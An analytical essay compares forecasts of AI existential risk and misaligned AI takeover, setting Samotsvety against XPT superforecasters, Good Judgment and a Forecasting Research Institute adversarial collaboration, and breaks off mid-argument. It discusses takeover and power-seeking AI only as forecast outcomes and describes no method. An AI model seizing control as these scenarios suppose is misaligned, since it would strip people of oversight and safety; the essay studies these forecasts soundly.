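| Date | Forecasters | Outcome | Condition | Deadline | Pooling rule | Result | Range |
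|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2022 | 11 | Misaligned AI takeover | No catastrophe before APS-AI | 2100 | Geometric mean of odds, highest and lowest dropped | 25% | 3–91.5% |
| Sept 2022 | 11 | Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI by 2070 (economic definition) | None | Same | 38% | 4–98% |
| Sept 2022 | 11 | AGI (economic definition) | None | 2100 | Same | 73% | 45–80% |
| Jan 2023 | 8 | AGI (Turing-test definition) | None | 2100 | Ordinary average | 81% | 67–93% |
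| Oct 2024 | 6 | AI directly kills over a million people in one year | None | Late 2034 | Geometric mean of odds, all answers kept | 10% | 1–40% |

The three groups of forecasters overlapped. The team pooled odds every time, and in 2023 it also gave the ordinary average. In both exercises that asked about risk, the forecasters disagreed far more about the risk than about the probability of AGI by 2100.

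The three risk figures don't form a trend because each has a different outcome, condition and deadline. A trend would require similar people to answer the same question at least twice. Samotsvety came closest to this with AGI by 2100, but it changed the definition of AGI between forecasts.

Only the 38% figure is conditional on AGI arriving. The 2024 figure covers just ten years, so it depends heavily on whether very capable systems appear in that time.

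### From a conditional risk to an overall one

Multiplying the 38% by the chance of AGI by 2070 gives the overall chance that AGI arrives by then and that AI causes an existential catastrophe at some point. Samotsvety gave no figure for AGI by 2070, but a straight line between its figures for earlier and later dates gives a rough value.

With the 2022 dates (32% by late 2042 and 73% by 2100):

- AGI by 2070: 32% + 28/58 × (73% − 32%) = 52%
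- Overall risk: 0.52 × 38% = 20%

With the 2023 dates (63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100):

- AGI by 2070: 63% + 20/50 × (81% − 63%) = 70%
- Overall risk: 0.70 × 38% = 27%

Neither 20% nor 27% is a Samotsvety forecast. The 27% figure combines AGI dates forecast in 2023 with a risk estimated in 2022, and only illustrates how much the new dates could matter. It depends on the assumptions that the conditional risk stayed at 38%, that linear interpolation gives a fair estimate for the years in between, and that the two definitions of AGI are comparable.

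The straight line probably overstates the difference. The forecasters thought AGI less likely to arrive in each later year than in the year before, so the true curve should rise faster at first and then flatten. The logarithmic curve that a reader fitted in the comments on Samotsvety's update gives 69% by 2070, almost the same as the straight line. But a curve of that shape through the two 2022 points gives 58%, compared with 52% for the straight line. The overall risks would then be 22% and 26%, so the new dates would add four percentage points rather than seven.

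The change of definition matters less here than it did for the forecasts of AGI within 20 years. If the economic transformation came five years after the first system able to pass the Turing test, the right figure to use would be the 2023 forecast for 2065, which is 68%. The overall risk would still be about 26%.

The 2022 definition also includes a rule, from Beckstead and colleagues, that any AI that causes an existential catastrophe counts as AGI. The 2022 multiplication therefore covers every AI catastrophe before 2070. The rule also raises the conditional risk slightly. Suppose that 52 of 100 futures contain AGI by 2070 and 20 of those end in catastrophe, but that two of the 20 catastrophes are caused by narrow systems that count as AGI only because of the rule. The rule then raises the risk from 18/50, or 36%, to 20/52, or 38%. The 2023 definition has no such rule, so the dates from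 that exercise may leave out a few of the futures that the 38% covers.

The overall figures also leave out AGI that arrives after 2070. The 2022 timeline forecast gives a 21% chance that it arrives between 2070 and 2100. If AGI were just as dangerous in those years, including them would add eight percentage points to the 20% figure, but the survey had no question about the danger of AGI arriving that late.

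The same multiplication gives the subgroup of five an overall risk of about 12% on the 2022 dates (51% × 23%). Beckstead's probabilities give about 6% (41% × 15%), assuming his chance of AGI falls steadily from year to year as he described. However, he counted only catastrophes from loss of control.

Division can also show how much of a disagreement about risk is about dates. MacAskill's 3% for takeover this century is roughly an eighth of the team's 25%. In his review, Lifland worked out from the book's endnotes that MacAskill gave only about 33% to transformative AI (TAI) by 2100, against the team's 81%. Dividing the probability of takeover by the probability of TAI, as a commenter on the review did, gives about 9% for MacAskill (3/33) and 31% for the team. The team thought TAI was about two and a half times as likely as MacAskill did, and about three and a half times as likely to lead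 to takeover if it came. If MacAskill had adopted the team's 81% but kept his own view of how dangerous TAI would be, his 3% would have risen only to about 7%.

### If early AGI is more dangerous

The calculation so far assumes that AGI would be equally dangerous whether it arrived in 2030 or 2069. The survey doesn't test that assumption, because each forecaster gave a single risk estimate covering every arrival date up to 2070. The 38% is therefore an average over those dates, weighted by how likely each one seemed in September 2022. If the forecasters later expected AGI sooner, the weights would change, which could change the average.

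An invented example with two periods shows how this works. Let *w* be the share of the AGI-by-2070 futures in which AGI arrives by 2042, *E* the risk from AGI that early, and *L* the risk from AGI between then and 2070. The conditional risk *C* is:

C = w × E + (1 − w) × L

Suppose *E* is 45% and *L* is 27%. The 2022 dates give a *w* of 32/52, or 62%, while the 2023 dates give 51/70, or 73%. The results are:

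- 2022 dates: 0.62 × 45% + 0.38 × 27% = 38%
- 2023 dates: 0.73 × 45% + 0.27 × 27% = 40%

Even if the forecasters had not changed their view of how dangerous AGI would be in each period, their answer to the survey question would have risen by two percentage points, to 40%. The overall risk would then be 28% (0.70 × 40%), instead of the 27% calculated with the conditional risk unchanged.

These invented risks are only one of many pairs that fit the survey. If early AGI had a lower risk of 30%, late AGI would need a risk of about 51% to give an average of 38%. The new dates would then lower the conditional risk to about 36% and give an overall risk of 25%. If late AGI were instead completely safe, early AGI would need a risk of about 62%, and the new dates would raise the conditional risk to about 45% and the overall risk to about 31%. That is the extreme case, so changing only the dates in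 this two-period model cannot raise the conditional risk above about 45%. For most plausible pairs, the overall risk rises mainly because AGI by 2070 has become more likely, and only a little because it comes earlier within that period.

Early AGI may be more dangerous because it would leave researchers less time to work on alignment, and governments and companies less time to learn from smaller failures. But a later date could also change which developers are in the lead. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* considers a future in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2035, rather than sooner. By then, current AI would have had about a decade to spread through the economy and society, which might leave institutions better prepared. There would also be a substantial chance that China was in the lead, especially if it could make its own advanced chips.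 Whether that would make a catastrophe more likely depends on how the leading countries would behave towards each other.

Samotsvety didn't publish forecasters' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived before 2030, in the 2030s, between 2040 and 2070, and so on, along with the chance of AGI arriving in each period. Those estimates would have shown how the team thought the risk depended on when AGI arrives, and anyone could have combined the risk for each period with the 2023 dates. The closest thing in any of the three exercises is one forecaster's pair of estimates in 2024, for mass deaths with and without ASI.

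Lifland did ask the public, five days after the survey results came out. Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, noted that he knew of no earlier survey about how AI risk varies with the arrival date, and invited readers to give their probabilities. He called his own answers exploratory:

| When AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Existential catastrophe, given arrival then |
|---|---|---|
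| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives about 50%, which matched his initial guess. The 50% figure is higher than the 35% in his review because it covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI and has no deadline.

Lifland's risk estimates fall the later AGI arrives, but much more gently than in the invented example. If he moved 20 percentage points of his arrival probability from after 2060 to the 2030s, his total risk would rise by only two points (0.20 × 10%). He thought extra time would matter most if safety depends on difficult technical work. He was less sure it would help with coordination, because the developers racing for AGI might by then be more hostile to coordinating. If the rest of the team had a similar view, using the 2023 dates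 would hardly have changed the 38% figure.

But there is no particular reason to think they did. Most of the readers who responded also gave lower risks for later dates, and many of their estimates fell faster than Lifland's. Daniel Kokotajlo's fell from 95% for AGI before 2025 to 50% for AGI after 2060. A few respondents gave higher risks for later dates, including one whose estimate rose from 28% to 63%. These people chose to take part, so their answers are weak evidence about Samotsvety's views, but they show that thoughtful people can disagree even about whether the risk falls or rises if AGI arrives later.

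The two-period example also leaves out why the forecasters changed their dates. Samotsvety's forecasters became more confident of early AGI partly because they had used the latest language models. Someone impressed by those models might also have concluded that such systems were easier to align than they had feared, or that companies would deploy them recklessly. Either conclusion would change *E* and *L* themselves, and we can't tell from the dates alone which one the forecasters reached.

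### The effect of excluding earlier catastrophes

The 25% estimate for takeover has a different condition, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". Lifland had used a similar condition in his review, where he left out other catastrophes for simplicity and to be consistent with estimates of risks unrelated to AI, in which he thought people often did the same.

The condition almost certainly raises the figure, because a disaster that stops anyone from building APS-AI also prevents an AI takeover. If the chance of such a disaster is *q*, the overall chance of takeover is 25% × (1 − *q*), which is about 24% if *q* is 5% and 20% if *q* is 20%.

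The team's own answers give some idea of a realistic value. The gap between TAI and AGI by 2100 in the 2022 survey suggests at most about 10% if the two milestones are equivalent. In 2023, two forecasters put the chance of AGI ever arriving at 80–90% because other catastrophes might prevent it, which suggests 10–20%. Applying that 10–20% in full would lower the 25% to 20–22.5%. But the other six forecasters gave no such limit, and some of the disasters those two had in mind could come after 2100, so the upper part of the 20–22.5% range is probably more useful.

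The survey didn't say how bad a catastrophe has to be to count. Civilisation might recover from a large nuclear war and build APS-AI by 2090. If a forecaster excluded that future as well, the effect would depend on how likely takeover was after the recovery. Suppose 20% of futures contain a severe disaster, half of those recover in time to build APS-AI, and 40% of the recovered ones end in takeover. The chance of takeover across all the disaster futures is then 20%, and the overall figure is 24% (0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 20%). Excluding disasters would lower the estimate only if takeover were more than 25% likely across all the disaster futures, for example because a war had pushed governments to build dangerous systems in a hurry. That could happen in some futures, but they would have to be common enough to outweigh those in which nobody builds APS-AI.

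The condition also matters less if AGI arrives earlier, because there is less time for something else to go wrong first. With a constant 0.2% chance per year of a disaster that ends AI development, the chance of one is about 4% over 20 years and 11% over 60. If APS-AI were otherwise certain to arrive at the end of that time, the 25% would become 24% for the 20-year period and 22% for the 60-year period.

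The 20% and 27% worked out above don't need this correction, because the forecasts of AGI dates already account for the possibility of earlier catastrophes. The 25% assumes that no other disaster happens, so it isn't directly comparable with either figure.

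## The distance from superforecaster medians

From June to October 2022, while Samotsvety was preparing its own survey, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with a much larger group of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and existential risk in general. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was about 2%, while Samotsvety put the probability of a misaligned AI takeover by then at 25%.

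### How the XPT worked

Participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams, over four stages. Each team also wrote up its main arguments. The institute wanted to reward accuracy, which is difficult when nobody will know the answer until 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and the closest predictions scored best. Good written arguments could also win prizes.

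XPT participants had months to think, compared with Samotsvety's few weekly meetings, but they also had to consider nuclear war, pandemics and dozens of shorter-range questions.

The tournament used two thresholds for disasters caused by AI:

- Catastrophe: more than 10% of humans die within five years.
- Extinction: the human population falls below 5,000.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

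| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

About 30 AI experts answered these questions. The table includes 88 superforecasters, eight more than the tournament's stated total, and Hadshar doesn't explain the difference.

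The experts' probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction from AI was about eight times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, in percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI.

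The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI one (4% against 2.13%), but they thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons (0.38% against 0.074%). When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, they gave AI the largest share.

### How far apart the figures are

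| XPT median by 2100 | Value | Samotsvety's 25% divided by it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 12 | 23 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 66 | 25 |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 12% | 2.1 | 13 |
| Extinction, AI experts | 3% | 8.3 | 22 |

Using the superforecasters' median for extinction (0.38%) instead of catastrophe (2.13%) makes the ratio more than five times as large, but adds only about two percentage points to the difference. The ratio is more useful for comparing how two groups see the world, because a forecaster has to reject much more of the argument to reach 0.38% than to reach 2.13%. The difference in percentage points is more useful for deciding how much risk there is to remove.

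A subgroup of five Samotsvety forecasters who had not been closely involved in effective altruism before joining gave a 14% probability of AI takeover. This is still between six and seven times the superforecasters' median for catastrophe, but close to the experts' 12%.

The averaging methods also differ. The XPT figures are medians, while Samotsvety dropped its highest and lowest answers and pooled the odds of the rest. This difference can't account for much of the gap, because the lowest of Samotsvety's eleven answers on takeover was 3%, so any average would be at least 3%, which is above the superforecasters' 2.13%. All four Samotsvety members listed as superforecasters must therefore have given takeover a higher probability than the median XPT superforecaster gave to an AI catastrophe.

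### Why no XPT question matches the takeover question

A bloodless takeover wouldn't count under either XPT question, nor would one in which a tenth of humanity died over 30 years instead of five. A takeover that killed almost everyone but left 50,000 people in a reserve would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

Conversely, an XPT catastrophe doesn't have to be a takeover. A war fought with obedient AI systems would presumably count if it killed a billion people.

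Samotsvety's 2024 question is more similar to the superforecasters' question because it also counts deaths. But its threshold is about 1 million deaths, while theirs is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million, so this comparison is no better.

It is possible to work out how much the definitions could explain. Let *d* be the share of takeovers that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Every such takeover is also an XPT catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster's probability of takeover can't be higher than their probability of catastrophe divided by *d*:

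P(takeover) ≤ P(catastrophe) / d

| Share of takeovers that are this deadly | Highest possible takeover probability at the superforecasters' 2.13% | At the AI experts' 12% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1% | 12% |
| Half | 4.3% | 24% |
| A quarter | 8.5% | 48% |

These are upper limits, because some of the catastrophes would be wars or deliberate misuse. Someone who shared the superforecasters' median could give takeover a 25% probability only if they thought that at most about one takeover in twelve would be that deadly. That view is possible but unusual among people who worry about takeover. Someone who shared the experts' median could agree with Samotsvety completely if they thought just under half of takeovers would be that deadly. The difference in definitions could therefore explain all of the gap with the experts, but probably only a modest part of the gap with the superforecasters.

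Samotsvety's forecast was also conditional on no other catastrophe coming before APS-AI, while the XPT forecasts were not. Without that condition, the team's figure would still be about ten times the superforecasters' median.

### When the two groups expected AGI

XPT participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares the superforecasters' forecasts with those from Samotsvety in January 2023, which used an adversarial Turing test as the criterion for AGI.

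| AGI by | XPT superforecasters | Samotsvety | Samotsvety's odds divided by the superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.0% | 31% | 44 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 63% | 6.6 |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 81% | 1.4 |

The groups' forecasts for the century were very similar, despite enormous disagreement about the next few years. Samotsvety had been even closer to the superforecasters in September 2022, while the XPT was still running, when it gave AGI a 73% chance by 2100. That was slightly below the superforecasters' figure, although Samotsvety used the economic definition.

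Only about 30 superforecasters and five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. The experts gave a 9% chance of AGI by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 87% by 2100. For the later dates, their estimates were either between those of the superforecasters and Samotsvety or slightly above both.

Another XPT question comes closer to Samotsvety's definition. Participants forecast when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046. Samotsvety's forecasters put the year by which AGI is 50% likely at 2041 on average, about two decades before the superforecasters' median.

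### Arrival and aftermath

If the groups nearly agree that AGI will exist by 2100, most of their disagreement about risk must concern what happens afterwards. Dividing each group's risk by its probability of advanced AI gives a rough idea of how much:

- XPT superforecasters: 2.13/74.8 = about 3% catastrophe given AGI
- Samotsvety: 25/81 = about 31% takeover given TAI

The two groups' overall estimates differ by a factor of 12. Their probabilities of advanced AI differ by a factor of only 1.1 (81/74.8), and their probabilities of catastrophe given advanced AI account for the remaining factor of 11. If the superforecasters had adopted Samotsvety's 81% but kept their own conditional probability of catastrophe, their 2.13% would have risen to 2.3%. If they had kept their own probability of advanced AI but adopted Samotsvety's conditional probability, it would have risen to 23%.

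This calculation has several weaknesses. The most basic one is that dividing two medians doesn't give the median forecaster's conditional probability. Consider three invented forecasters who think that only AGI could cause an AI catastrophe:

| Forecaster | AGI by 2100 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe given AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| B | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| C | 95% | 30% | 32% |
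| Median | 75% | 2% | 10% |

Dividing the medians of the first two columns gives 2/75, or 2.7%, while the median of the forecasters' own conditional probabilities is 10%. An error that large in the XPT figure could reduce the gap in aftermath from a factor of 11 to about three, but the real error could also go in the other direction. In addition, 88 superforecasters answered the catastrophe question, while about 30 answered the one about Bostrom.

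The calculation also ignores when AGI arrives within the century. The superforecasters put only 27% (20.5/74.8) of their probability of AGI by 2100 on arrival by 2050, compared with 78% (63/81) for Samotsvety. A later arrival leaves fewer years for a disaster before 2100, so some of the apparent disagreement about the danger is about dates. In the extreme case where only AGI that arrived by 2050 left enough time, the two groups would differ by a factor of three (63/20.5) on whether AGI arrives in time and by a factor of almost four on whether disaster follows. The second factor would still account for slightly more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

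The third problem, which is harder to dismiss, is that the superforecasters thought AGI was much less likely to arrive by 2070 than Samotsvety did. After the tournament, the institute asked participants about this using almost the same economic definition of AGI as Samotsvety's 2022 survey. The superforecasters' median was 13%, while Samotsvety's 2022 answers imply about 52%. If the superforecasters had this kind of AGI in mind when they answered the catastrophe question, disagreement about whether AGI will arrive could explain more of the gap than disagreement about what happens afterwards.

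But the 13% doesn't fit well with their other answers. Many of the same people had given a median date of 2060 for the system that passes the Turing test. They might have expected such a system to take decades to transform the economy, but Hadshar also found inconsistencies within the follow-up survey. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, while about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, by the end of 2072. The institute didn't reward accuracy in this survey, and the forecasters didn't discuss their answers.

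The follow-up survey also asked directly about the probability of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. During the tournament, the superforecasters who took part in the survey had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they put human extinction at 1% by 2100, more than four times as high, and 3% by 2200. Samotsvety's estimate on the same assumption was 38%, but it covered the wider category of existential catastrophe and had no deadline.

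A later project by the institute supports the view that most of the disagreement is about what happens after advanced AI arrives. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the project in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). It brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, the same as Samotsvety's figure for takeover, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet the two groups gave similar chances, 88% and 90% respectively, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

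The institute chose these people because they disagreed about risk, so the 250-fold gap between them is unsurprising. Their agreement about the arrival of advanced AI is more informative, though Karger cautioned that the two groups might have imagined systems of quite different ability when they read the same definition.

### The closest match in wording

The best comparison comes from a project run by Good Judgment, a company that organises many superforecasters. The FTX Future Fund commissioned the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Carlsmith describes it in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters first reviewed his report and made their forecasts alone. They then moved to a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them and they could challenge one another. After a last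 round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

The additional questions closely follow those the Future Fund set for its prize, so they resemble the three that the FTX Foundation sent to Samotsvety.

| Question | Good Judgment, May 2023 | Samotsvety, September 2022 | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 (Samotsvety: within 20 years) | 12% | 32% | 2.7 | 20 |
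| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 73% | 1.2 | 13 |
| Existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 6% | 38% | 6.3 | 32 |

The catastrophe questions still differ in cause and time span. Good Judgment asked only about catastrophes from loss of control, and only up to 2200, while Samotsvety's forecasters could count any existential catastrophe caused by AI at any date. The rough 31% for takeover given TAI is a fairer comparison on cause, although it stops at 2100. It is about five times Good Judgment's 6%, and the subgroup's equivalent figure of 16% is between two and three times that 6%.

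Good Judgment also asked about AGI by 2070, which makes it possible to split the gap without mixing definitions as much as before. The superforecasters gave it 40%, compared with about 52% interpolated from Samotsvety's answers. Multiplying by each group's conditional risk gives:

- Good Judgment: 0.40 × 6% = 2.4%
- Samotsvety: 0.52 × 38% = 20%

The groups differ overall by a factor of eight, with a factor of 1.3 coming from arrival and 6.3 from aftermath. This split agrees with the first XPT calculation rather than the one based on the 13%. Calculating it also takes only one multiplication for each group, because both answered the conditional question directly, though multiplying medians is no more exact than dividing them.

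Superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 13% in the XPT's follow-up survey and 40% in Good Judgment's project. Timing may explain some of the difference. The XPT survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some participants may have answered before they had seen much of ChatGPT. Good Judgment's forecasters also discussed their answers and could revise them, and they may have been different people. There is therefore no single superforecaster estimate for AGI, but both groups gave low probabilities to disaster once AGI exists.

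Good Judgment's superforecasters also gave a 1% probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises come true by 2070. Carlsmith's figure in the original report was 5%, and Lifland's was 30%. The 1% is consistent with the 2.4% above, which allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen.

The superforecasters' 6% is just below the Future Fund's lower prize threshold of 7%. Samotsvety's 38% is above the upper threshold of 35%, but it covers more kinds of catastrophe. The rough 31% for takeover given TAI is below that threshold.

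### Superforecasters in 2026

The superforecasters the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed for its June 2026 report expect AGI considerably earlier than those in the XPT did. The institute asked how likely it is that more than half the members of its LEAP forecasting panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming a majority does agree before 2100, the superforecasters' median year for that agreement is 2047, and the experts' is 2050.

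The XPT's question about Bostrom is a reasonable counterpart, because it also depends on someone declaring that AGI exists. To make the dates comparable, the earlier forecasts must also be conditioned on AGI arriving by 2100. Half of the superforecasters' 74.8% is 37.4%, and a straight line between their 2050 and 2100 answers reaches that level in about 2066. Half of Samotsvety's 81% is 40.5%, and its January 2023 forecasts reach that level in about 2035.

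| Forecast | Median year of AGI, if it arrives by 2100 |
|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | about 2066 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | about 2035 |

The gap between superforecasters' dates and Samotsvety's old ones has thus fallen from about 31 years to about 12, though differences in wording and in who answered may account for some of the change.

The superforecasters on the panel have also come to expect a larger impact from AI. Each participant spread their probability over several levels of importance. In the first wave of the survey, superforecasters most often gave the highest probability to AI being the "technology of the decade". In the eighth wave, the most common choice among those who had also answered the first was "technology of the century", which 43% of them thought most likely.

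Expecting AGI sooner would not be enough to bring the superforecasters' risk figure close to Samotsvety's. If the XPT superforecasters had become certain of AGI by 2100 and otherwise kept their views, their overall risk would have risen to the rough 3% they gave for catastrophe given AGI. The increase would be larger if an earlier arrival leaves more time for a disaster. On the extreme assumption that only AGI by 2050 could cause a catastrophe before 2100, their 2022 answers imply a risk of about 10% from such AGI (2.13/20.5). Raising the chance of AGI by 2050 to 50% would then give an overall risk of about 5%, a fifth of Samotsvety's 25%. To get much closer, they would have to judge AGI more dangerous than they did in 2022, and a forecast of when it arrives doesn't show whether they do.

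## Explanations for the gap and evidence on accuracy

Samotsvety and the superforecasters disagree mainly about how dangerous AGI would be once it exists. One possible reason is that Samotsvety attracted people who already worried about AI. Another is that its members had studied the subject more closely than other forecasters. Lifland also thought Samotsvety's members were better forecasters.

### Who took part

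Six of the eleven people who answered the 2022 survey had been closely involved in effective altruism before they joined Samotsvety. In the XPT, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage that a commenter quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Groups with a larger share of people from the movement tended to give higher risk figures. Three groups are too few to establish a cause, and people could have joined the movement because they already shared its worries or picked up those worries after joining.

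The separate figure for the five other Samotsvety forecasters, 14% for takeover, closes only about a quarter of the gap with the XPT superforecasters on a logarithmic scale. This is only a partial check, because the five had also read Carlsmith's report and discussed it with the rest of the team. Their figure therefore doesn't show what forecasters with no connection to the movement would have said.

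Answering the survey was also voluntary, and people who find AI risk implausible may be less inclined to take part. Samotsvety's page profiles five members who did not answer, though some may have joined later. Missing answers alone can't explain the gap. If all five had given the superforecasters' median of 2.13%, the pooled figure for the sixteen, again without the highest and lowest answers, would have been about 11%, still more than five times that median.

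Volunteering may have affected the XPT's experts more. Another commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter guessed that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas and therefore more willing to accept arguments for extreme risks. The same could be true of people who choose to spend several weeks discussing a report on power-seeking AI, but nobody has tested this on either group.

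### How much the forecasters had studied

Lifland's own explanation was that most other forecasters had not done the reading. He ranked the sources of AI risk forecasts by how much weight he gave them when deferring to others:

1. Individuals with great judgment who have spent a very long time forecasting AI risk, such as Cotra and Carlsmith.
2. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts.
3. Pooled forecasts from superforecasters.
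4. Individual AI experts with great judgment who haven't spent much time on such forecasts. He was least sure about this group and could imagine it anywhere from second to fourth.

Lifland gave little weight to anything else. He admitted he was biased in placing his own team above superforecasters, but was fairly confident in the order. He wasn't simply ranking higher estimates first, since Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 was well below his own.

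A reader asked why the team's 25% was about ten times the 2–2.5% that Metaculus showed at the time. Lifland replied that Metaculus rewards people for shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's report. Metaculus also pools forecasts from anyone who opens an account, rather than from a selected group.

Lifland pointed out that a second Metaculus forecast, which gives more weight to users with better records, was barely more accurate than the ordinary community forecast. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.438, compared with 0.426 for the community forecast (higher is better). This slightly weakens his argument, because it suggests that giving stronger forecasters more weight doesn't always help much. His point about reading is more persuasive, since a forecaster with a good general record may still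 not know what is in the Carlsmith report.

A superforecaster who commented on the post partly agreed with him. The commenter wrote that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could and have no incentive to research every question deeply. The commenter placed individual superforecasters between Metaculus and an ideal group, and Samotsvety seemed close to that ideal. Samotsvety lacked the diversity of Metaculus or Good Judgment and their more sophisticated methods of pooling forecasts, but the commenter thought these advantages mattered less than extra effort by well-calibrated people.

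Some XPT participants described similar problems. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics.

Lack of reading can't fully explain the gap, because Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report before estimating a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070.

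### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

One aim of the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person project, which Karger described and which ran in April and May 2023, was to test whether more engagement would bring the two sides together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a full account of this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the report, had also answered Samotsvety's 2022 survey.

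The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds.

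The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The question is narrower than Samotsvety's because it excludes a takeover that leaves billions of people alive in a working economy.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
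|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from a factor of 250 to a factor of about 170. Arguments made during the project explain only part of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said the reason was how governments and the public were responding to AI risk, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out.

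The two groups disagreed about four main things:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed human abilities in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly and put little trust in long theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents.

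Survival in remote places explains only a little of the disagreement. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. Including takeovers without mass deaths probably wouldn't have closed the gap between their forecasts for 2100 either. When the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, whether or not that was bad, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

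The groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human wellbeing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms, and the concerned group gave 40%. The concerned group expected most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. They therefore disagreed more about whether AI would do great harm this century than about whether it ever would. Samotsvety's takeover question stops at 2100, where disagreement about the speed of events has its largest effect.

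### What the failure to agree shows

Rosenberg and colleagues regard the project as moderate evidence against the idea that the sides disagree because they haven't understood each other. Both could list most of the other side's best arguments. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics often made the opposite point, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Lifland had made a similar complaint in his review of Carlsmith's report.

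Another commenter objected that the institute had chosen the sceptics for their scepticism, so their failure to change their views is weaker evidence against the concerned group's arguments than the same result from randomly chosen superforecasters would be. A participant in the original XPT replied that the superforecasters there had not been chosen for scepticism, and they hadn't changed their views much either.

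Simple arithmetic also limits what the result can show. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1%, and let *x* be the chance that they will end at 1% or more. Their current forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, so:

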